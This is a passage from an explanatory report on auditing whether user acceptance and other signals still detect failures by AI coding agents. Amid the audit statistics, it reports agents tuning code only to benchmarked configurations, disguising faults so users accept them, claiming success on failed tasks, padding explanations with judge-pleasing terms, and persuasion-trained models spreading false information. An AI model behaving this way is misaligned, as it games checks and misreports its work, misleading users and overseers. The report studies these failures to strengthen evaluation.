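Unlike Mittal and Gupta's attacker, most developers aren't trying to exploit the tests they use, and studies of well-known tests found much less damage than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used for almost a decade, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 lower on the new ImageNet set.

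Accuracy dropped least for the later models, whereas overfitting should have hurt them most, since their developers had the longest time to tune them to the old images. For each additional point of accuracy on the old tests, models gained 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could almost exactly reproduce the old ImageNet scores by using only the easiest new images.

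Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions. Contestants had checked their progress against the public test many times but were scored on the final test only once. The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public test.

There are several possible reasons. Blum and Hardt point out that people who use a test only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best unknowingly imitate the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers another explanation, which is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing a hundred of them reveals much less about the test set than testing a hundred unrelated ones.

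Later results are more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best training settings. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning. The other 40% overtuned to some degree, ending with settings that looked better in validation but did worse on new data than settings already tried.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tested AI agents that do machine-learning research. One agent searched for improvements using a validation set, then described its solution in a short prompt to a second agent, which had only the training data. Improvements that fit into a short prompt generally carried over, perhaps because it has little room for details of particular validation cases. This no longer held when the first agent had access to the validation data itself, so this result also depended on keeping the data sealed.

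Gallego's results are less reassuring. Nobody had asked the models to cheat. Of 53 programs that became at least 5% faster in the measured configurations, 16 (30%) showed no comparable gain in the hidden one. For example, a program by Claude Opus 4.7 was 8.14 times as fast as the original in the measured configurations but slower than the original in the hidden one, because the model had optimised only the case it knew the benchmark used. Two of the 16 failures were harmless, since the hardware left no room for improvement, but two other programs gave wrong results.

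The difference from the image studies makes sense, because Recht and colleagues looked for new images as similar as possible to the old ones, while Gallego's final check deliberately changed the task. A program can also recognise a configuration and behave differently in it, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did with gullible users. The image studies are therefore good evidence that occasional reuse by human developers does limited harm, but much weaker evidence about an agent that can tell one kind of case from another, or about an automated search that queries a panel thousands of times.

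For searches that must choose and judge candidates using the same pool of cases, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes repeatedly splitting the pool into a part for scoring candidates and a held-out part. This reduces the advantage the winning candidate gets from luck.

### Rotating the reward

A company might try to prevent gaming by changing what it rewards, such as acceptance one day and edit persistence the next. The economics of incentives explains why this could work on people but probably not on an AI agent's policy.

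Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analysed a worker who knows which of his two tasks is easier for him, when his employer doesn't. If he knows the pay formula, he puts too much of his effort into the easier task. The employer can instead commit to choosing at random between two formulas, each favouring a different task. A worker who dislikes risk will then divide his effort more evenly, to avoid being badly paid under either formula.

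Hiding the formula costs the employer money, because the worker wants compensation for the additional risk. Ederer and colleagues proved that a known formula is better if the worker has no private information about his preferences, if he isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer has little need for balanced effort.

Reinforcement learning normally maximises the average reward, which gives a policy no reason to avoid risk. Suppose one style of editing gets 95% acceptance and 45% persistence, while another gets 68% and 66%. If the company tosses a coin each session to choose which signal to reward, the styles average 70% and 67%, so training favours the first, just as it would if the company openly rewarded the average of the two signals. However, a vendor who would lose a contract if the chosen score fell below 60% has a good reason to prefer the second style.

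Rotating more slowly doesn't solve the problem, because the policy keeps much of what it learned from earlier targets. If the company rewards acceptance in January and persistence in February, acceptance still isn't an independent measure in February.

Hiding the measure isn't always best, even for people. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares a test to police looking for speeding drivers. Suppose there are ten roads and one police car, the fine is $100, and speeding is worth $20 to a driver. If the car's location is secret, the expected fine is only $10, so drivers speed on all ten roads. Announcing the location makes at least one road safe. If speeding is worth only $5, secrecy deters it on all ten roads, while announcing the location would leave nine unprotected.

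By the same reasoning, if a customer can check very little and broad improvements would be expensive for its vendor, the customer may do better to announce exactly which faults it will look for. Secret checks work better when they are frequent enough, or carry large enough penalties, to make the vendor careful everywhere.

### Rotating the audit and keeping anchors

Rotating an audit is meant to replace cases that developers have come to know or that earlier results have partly revealed. This differs from rotating a reward, because audit results never train the policy.

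Replacing the panel makes scores harder to compare over time. Recht and colleagues carefully followed the original procedure to build a new ImageNet test set, and models' accuracy still fell by at least 11 points. A company that replaced its panel this way could conclude that its agent had got worse when the new cases were just harder.

One solution is to keep some cases as anchors. Suppose a company has a panel of 2,000 cases, and the current version of its agent fails 20% of them. For the next quarter, the company keeps 1,000 cases as anchors and replaces the rest. The new version fails 15% of the anchors and 22% of the new cases. The agent has improved by about five points on the anchors, so the new cases are probably harder, and the old version would have failed about 27% of them. With only 100 anchors, the five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

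Anchors also stay in use longest, so they are the most likely to leak. If the new version did better on them only because they had got into the training data, the company would wrongly conclude that the new cases were harder and might miss a real decline. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes this problem in school tests, where teachers prepare students for familiar questions. This can make the linking questions easier and build inflated scores into the scale itself.

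They discuss a remedy in which students from another school system, who haven't prepared for the test, answer both sets of questions. This is much easier with software, because a company can store an old version of its agent and run it on the new panel. The stored version can't have learned anything in the meantime. The company also has to store the tools and software libraries the old version used, or a change in those could look like a change in difficulty.

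*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent that Meta tests repeatedly during development. It used 574 past test runs to compare ways of estimating the full test score from fewer questions. The most accurate method chose each question based on the agent's earlier answers. With 200 questions, 38.5% of the full test, its average error was about one percentage point. Meta nevertheless adopted fixed subsets with a balanced mix of difficulty because they were simpler to run. A fixed subset makes versions of the agent easy to compare, but its questions are used the most. The study also measured accuracy by agreement with the full test, so a subset would also miss any failure that the full test misses.

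### Audit items inside the ordinary test

The federal test that exposed inflated scores in Texas was separate from the state test. Koretz and Béguin point out that separate tests are often unavailable, cover only some grades, and may not motivate students. They propose putting audit questions inside the ordinary test instead.

Audit questions avoid patterns that teachers can exploit. For example, a preparation book for a Massachusetts test told students to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions about right-angled triangles usually had whole-number answers. An audit question could use a triangle without whole-number sides. If students improve on the familiar questions but not on the audit questions, the gain probably comes from test preparation.

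A study of Kentucky's state test had used a weaker version of this, comparing reused questions with new ones. In three of four mathematics comparisons, the new questions were relatively harder for schools whose scores had risen fastest. There was no such pattern in reading. Koretz and Béguin think the method probably missed some inflation, because the new questions resembled the old ones.

For a coding agent, audit tasks could look like ordinary requests but contain a fault that produces no error message. If the agent gets better at ordinary requests but not at audit tasks, it may have learned to repair only the faults users see. The company would have to exclude the audit tasks from training and from its usage statistics.

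Koretz and Béguin describe several schedules for audit questions. In one, the first year's students answer three blocks of questions, which establishes how hard each block is. Later years can then use one block at a time and still have comparable results. But in the first year nobody knows which shortcuts teachers will discover, so the questions may miss them. Adding questions later lets the designers target known shortcuts, but they can't tell how inflated scores had already become. An AI company can avoid this trade-off if it has kept old versions of its agent, because it can write a new audit task this year and run last year's agent on it.

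Koretz and Béguin argue that making the entire test unpredictable would require too many new questions and make scores hard to compare from year to year. They also warn that everyone in a school system benefits from rising scores, so an independent party may need to run the audit. An AI company's product team similarly benefits when its usage metrics improve.

### Measuring the wrong thing

Sealing can't correct a poor choice of test cases. Mittal and Gupta stress that their theorem doesn't show that an audit covers everything its users care about. If a panel checks only whether code passes tests, the agent can raise its score honestly while its code becomes less secure.

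A fixed panel also becomes less representative as users' work changes. Suppose an agent fails 5% of ordinary requests and 25% of requests involving a new programming framework. If the framework accounts for 5% of the panel but has grown to 30% of actual use, the panel will show a failure rate of 6% when the true rate is 11%. Reweighting the cases can correct this if the panel contains enough examples of the new work. If it contains none, the company has to add recent sessions and use anchors or a stored version to connect the old results to the new ones.

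A panel of prepared cases, like OpenAI's simulated replies, gets no reactions from real users, so it can't show whether users have become less likely to reject a failure.

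## Re-testing whether a signal still separates good work from failure

To find out whether users still reject failures, a company has to determine, without relying on users' reactions, which real sessions failed, and then compare the results with those reactions. It should do this before it first trains on a signal and again for each major version.

### The audit

1. Draw sessions at random from everything the version did in a set period, including those that users accepted.
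2. Have reviewers decide whether each session did what the user needed, without seeing the user's reaction or the version number.
3. Add the reactions and count the accepted and rejected successes and the accepted and rejected failures.
4. Calculate the share of failures that users rejected, the share of successes they rejected, and the likelihood ratio, each with a confidence interval.
5. Compare these with the values from before training, and keep the results out of training.

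Reviewers shouldn't see the user's reaction because it can influence their verdict. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, studied how to check a language model's labels of whether advertised jobs were remote. A human reader also labeled the advertisements, and the relationship between those labels and pay was about three times as steep when the reader could see the salary, though the difference wasn't conclusive. Likewise, a reviewer who knows that the user accepted an edit may check it less thoroughly for faults.

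### Why rejected sessions aren't enough

Failures are more common among rejected sessions, but an audit of only those sessions misses the failures that users accepted. In case B of the 1,000-session example, users began accepting more failures, so the number of failures among the rejected sessions fell from 120 to 60. A team that read only those sessions would think it had halved its failures, when the total was still 200.

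Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors use the definitive test mainly on patients whose first test was positive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this makes the first test seem to catch more cases than it does. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients, 100 of whom have abnormal scans. Doctors biopsy 75 of those 100 and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5.

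Among patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so the 5 missed cases represent about 50. The 50 detected cases represent about 67, so the scan actually detected about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

Farahat found the same problem in the job advertisements. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs, but checking the jobs it labelled as remote wouldn't have revealed this, because nearly all of them were remote. The jobs it missed paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught. This made the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs nearly 40% too small, and labelling more advertisements wouldn't have helped. About two-thirds of the error came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many. The failures that users accept probably differ from other failures too, since they tend to look the most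 like good work.

### How many sessions to audit

The precision of an audit depends mostly on how many failures it contains. If users accepted a share *p*₁ of failures before training and *p*₂ afterwards, the number of failures to audit in each version is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. For a rise from 40% to 70%, the formula gives about 40 failures per version. Finding them takes about 200 random sessions if 20% of sessions fail, and 2,000 if 2% do. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes about 385 failures per version, or about 1,900 sessions at a 20% failure rate and 19,000 at 2%.

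The likelihood ratio is less precise because it combines two uncertain rates. With 200 sessions per version, the 95% interval is about 2.0 to 4.5 for a ratio of 3, and about 0.9 to 2.6 for a ratio of 1.5. When 20% of sessions fail, detecting that the ratio has halved takes about 80 failures per version. A team with a small budget should therefore first test how often users accept failed work.

A team can oversample rejected sessions if it then weights each audited session by the number of sessions it represents. In case B, it might audit half of the rejected sessions and a quarter of the accepted ones.

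| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 220 | 780 |
| Audited sessions | 110 | 195 |
| Failures found | 30 | 35 |
| Weight | 2 | 4 |
| Estimated failures | 60 | 140 |

The weights correct the estimated share of failures that users accept from 54% (35 of 65) to 70% (140 of 200).

Auditing the same number of cases from every group can waste effort. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's exam answers by how confident the model was, then estimated how often it answered correctly. With 200 answers checked, the estimate was typically off by 4.56 percentage points when the same number came from each group, and by 2.46 points when more came from larger groups.

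Oversampling rejections also mostly turns up failures that users already catch. Suppose 200 of 10,000 sessions fail, and users accept 7,920 sessions, including 80 of the failures. A reviewer would have to read about 100 accepted sessions to find one failure. To find these failures faster, the team needs another warning sign, such as an error message in the log. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, sampled suspicious items more often within each group and weighted them to compensate. For a model that misread 1% of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way were about as useful as 900 random ones. The gain was much smaller where errors were common or the suspicion score predicted them poorly.

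Sessions that don't look suspicious still need checking, and they can account for most of the uncertainty in the estimated number of failures. Suppose a detector flags 400 of the 7,920 accepted sessions, including half of the 80 failures. The team reads all 400 and a random tenth of the rest, where it should find about four failures, each representing ten. If it happens to find only two, the estimate drops from 80 to 60. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one case that the scan missed instead of two raises the scan's estimated detection rate from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%.

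### Deciding which sessions failed

An audit can fail if whatever misled the user also misleads the reviewer. In Wen and colleagues' study, students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, but still misjudged more of them. The researchers warn that developers who spot-check a model could make the same mistakes. The bugs in their training setup make the size of the effect uncertain, but reviewers need something that users lacked, such as more time or tests the agent has never seen.

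Experts also disagree with one another. The research group METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, to review patches for their own projects without knowing which were written by AI and which by humans. They accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had in fact merged. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that, even after an adjustment for this inconsistency, they would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that had passed automatic tests.

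Such inconsistency can make a sound signal look damaged. Suppose reviewers misjudge 10% of successes and 10% of failures. In the 1,000-session example, the measured likelihood ratio before training would be 2.3 instead of 3. In case A, where the agent improved and users were as careful as before, it would be only 1.6, because most of the supposed failures would be misjudged successes. If a second reviewer independently checks every supposed failure and the team counts only those both reviewers call failures, the two ratios become 2.7 and 2.6.

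Running tests avoids some of these disagreements, but the tests can be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. Some tests reject correct work over details that the instructions never mentioned, and others pass incomplete work. Tests written by the agent are even weaker evidence. In *FeatureArc* (2026), which had agents build software in stages, the agents' own tests covered every requirement in 68% of stages, but in 45% of those stages the code still failed hidden tests. A test can cover the right behaviour but expect the wrong result, so an agent's report that all tests pass can also mislead the user.

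Later reverts and bug fixes are easy to collect but rare. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, a smaller share than for human commits. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a study in which a fix followed 3.68% of agents' merged contributions within 30 days. Reverts also depend on users reacting, so they miss faults that nobody notices. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that developers accepted some agents' fixes more often and merged them faster, but those agents didn't consistently produce better code.

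Tracing bugs back to the change that caused them may also partly measure how agents write commit messages. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) identified bug fixes by words such as "bug" and "fix" in commit messages, and traced slightly fewer bugs to agents than to people. But 55% of Claude Code's commits contain such words, a share about a third higher than for human commits in the same projects.

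Interviews can establish what the user needed, which a reviewer often has to guess. They are less reliable for checking whether the user judged the work well. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. A user who accepted an edit may similarly find reasons to defend it, so an interviewer should ask what the edit was supposed to do before showing what it did. Even so, users can supply information that model judges miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), model judges often preferred revisions made without the user's written feedback, although those revisions fixed the flaw less often.

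### Model judges

A model judge can read every session, and on average the best ones match human verdicts about as often as people agree with each other. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected human verdicts on 931 attempts by agents to do tasks on a phone. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time, and the best judge matched the final human verdict 90.9% of the time. Some judges erred mostly by passing failed attempts and others by failing successful ones, so switching judges between two audits could look like a change in the agent.

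Judges do much worse on failures that the agent presents as successes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that in two customer-service settings, nearly half of all failures ended with the agent claiming to have done the job. Advani measured how often a judge would rate such a failure as more suspicious than a real success, where guessing gives 50%. No judge scored above 65%, because the agent's confident closing language persuaded the judges. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 83%, though it might stop working once the agent's phrasing changes.

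*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how a useless judge can appear to work. A judge given only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of sessions with four kinds of planted fault. None of these faults changed the reply, so the judge flagged the fault-free versions just as often, for a likelihood ratio of 1. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 fault-free sessions. But the tasks were scripted for a simulated support desk, and the faults were ones a step-by-step check could reveal. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers caught from none to all of the planted bugs, depending on the model and on whether the code alone showed what was wrong. For example, a bug that breaks an insurance convention can look like ordinary arithmetic.

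*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that scored a program 4 out of 5 for robustness even though it would eventually run out of memory and crash. A human expert scored it 1. Four rounds of rewriting the judge's instructions didn't help. Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. In another case, an automatic optimiser filled an agent's explanations with terms the judge rewarded, which raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the agent better at finding defects.

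A company that wants to use a judge for audits should therefore keep it out of the reward. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models only to change another model's opinion of historical court cases, and the trained models began using more false information. The audit should also report how many failures the judge passes, since a judge with high overall accuracy can still pass many of them. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) derived a judge's instructions from sessions with known outcomes. This reduced the share of failures passed from 17.3% to 11.5%, a difference of only three sessions.

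A company can still use a biased judge if it corrects the judge's estimates using a random sample of sessions that people have reviewed. Suppose the judge labels 12% of all accepted sessions as failures. In a random sample of those sessions, the judge labels 13% as failures and human reviewers label 18% as failures. The company adds the five-point difference to 12% and estimates that 17% of accepted sessions failed. It has to correct accepted and rejected sessions separately. If the judge detects every failure that users reject but only half of the failures they accept, the acceptance rate for failures in case B will appear to be 54% instead of 70%.

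### Holding the tasks constant

A live audit's result can change because users bring different work. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, proposes a test that keeps the tasks the same. The team freezes a sample of tasks and the procedure for producing work on them, then records the signal and an independent expert judgement for each result. It repeats this with later versions and puts a confidence interval around any change in how closely the signal and the judgement agree. The team must choose the statistic and the sampling plan before it sees the new results, or it could pick the ones that make the signal look stable. If the signal rises while its relationship with quality weakens, the team should investigate.

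In case A, the correlation between rejection and failure falls from 0.36 to 0.21 only because failures have become rarer. The share of failures that users reject doesn't change, so it is a better measure here. Jarmak suggests using rates like this for yes-or-no verdicts.

Testing a usage signal on the frozen tasks also requires users. The company could pay developers to do the tasks, but they might read more carefully than customers do. The live audit uses customers' real reactions, but its tasks change over time, so a company that can afford both tests should run both. Jarmak built a related check that blocks results from being published if scores stop predicting whether merged code survives for 30 days, but it has never run on live data.

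### Faults that surface late

Some sessions that pass an audit will turn out to be failures. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) found that developers fix many faults within a week, while most of the others last for months or years. According to *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025), most incomplete security fixes in the Linux kernel were discovered after 50 to 200 days. After the first recorded crash, kernel bugs in *SoK* (2026) took a median of 35 days to fix, and 13% took over a year.

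The team should therefore treat its first verdicts as provisional and review the same sessions again later, say after 30 and 180 days. It should compare versions at the same age. In July, a version from January has had six months for its faults to surface and a version from June has had only one, so the newer version would look better even if it were equally faulty.

Late verdicts can show which kinds of fault the reviewers overlooked, and so what to look for in the next audit. But they come too late to guide training. Cursor's Composer can change every five hours, so a fault that surfaces after 90 days may be more than 400 updates old.

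### Failures nobody was looking for

A checklist finds only the failures its designers thought of, so someone also has to read sessions without one. Readers describe what went wrong in each session in their own words, then group similar notes and name the groups. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) applied this method to 170 security failures in code that had passed its tests. It identified ten kinds of failure and sorted them into missing protections, inadequate protections and newly introduced weaknesses.

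Running the agent again may not expose a new kind of failure. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes coding agents that submitted a wrong patch in all five attempts at a task, often because they had misread the task in the same way each time. To catch this, a reader has to reread the request and work out what it meant.

Reading a random sample of sessions finds common failures but not rare ones. If 300 random sessions contain no example of some failure, the team can be 95% confident that it affects less than about 1% of sessions. The language-switching fault in Codex affected less than 0.25%, so a team would have needed to read at least 1,200 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Free-text reports cover far more sessions, and users can describe problems in them that no form lists. But users can't report faults they don't notice, so the team needs both the reports and its own reading.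 After identifying a new failure, the team should measure how common it is in a fresh random sample, because the sessions that led to the discovery are not typical.

### When the ratio has fallen

The likelihood ratio can fall for several reasons, so the team should first check whether users' acceptance rate has changed within each kind of failure. If it hasn't, the ratio may have fallen only because the agent now makes fewer blatant mistakes. If users now accept more failures of the same kind, either the agent has learned to disguise them or users have become less careful.

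Whatever the cause, the company should stop using the signal as an alarm. In case B, the rejection rate fell from 28% to 22%, so an alarm set to go off when rejections rose would have stayed silent while users accepted 60 more failures. Jarmak points out that changing the threshold doesn't help, because a signal that no longer ranks work by quality won't do so at a different threshold. Jarmak recommends not using a weakened measure to decide which work is accepted until the team has re-established its relationship with quality.

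Recalibration can make the signal useful again for estimating totals. If users reject a share *a* of failures and *b* of successes, then

failure rate = (rejection rate − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*).

Before training, *a* was 60% and *b* was 20%. With these values, a rejection rate of 22% implies that 5% of sessions fail. With the audited value of 30% for *a*, the same rejection rate implies the correct figure of 20%. The new estimate is fragile, because a one-point change in the rejection rate now moves it by 10 points instead of 2.5. Recalibration also doesn't identify the individual failures that users accept, and it goes out of date if the signal stays in the reward.

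The remaining option is to remove the signal from the reward. No published study appears to have removed a damaged signal and then measured whether its likelihood ratio recovered. The nearest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who also trained a model on whether its answers were correct. When that model was wrong, it misled people far less often than the models trained on imitations of human approval. This suggests that a better reward does less damage to begin with. But the model had never learned to win approval, so the result doesn't show that removing a signal repairs the damage.

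Removing acceptance from the reward will probably restore the signal only partly. It takes away the incentive to disguise faults, but it doesn't penalise habits the agent has already learned, and users may keep accepting edits without reading them. Reverting to a version from before the signal entered training should undo more of what the agent learned, but the company would lose later improvements, which is why OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back only as far as March.

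A company could test this by continuing training from the damaged version twice, once with the signal in the reward and once without it, and retraining a third version from the older model. It would then assign users to the three versions at random and audit about 40 failures from each. That sample is large enough to detect a drop in the acceptance rate for failures from 70% back to 40%, but too small to measure a partial recovery precisely.
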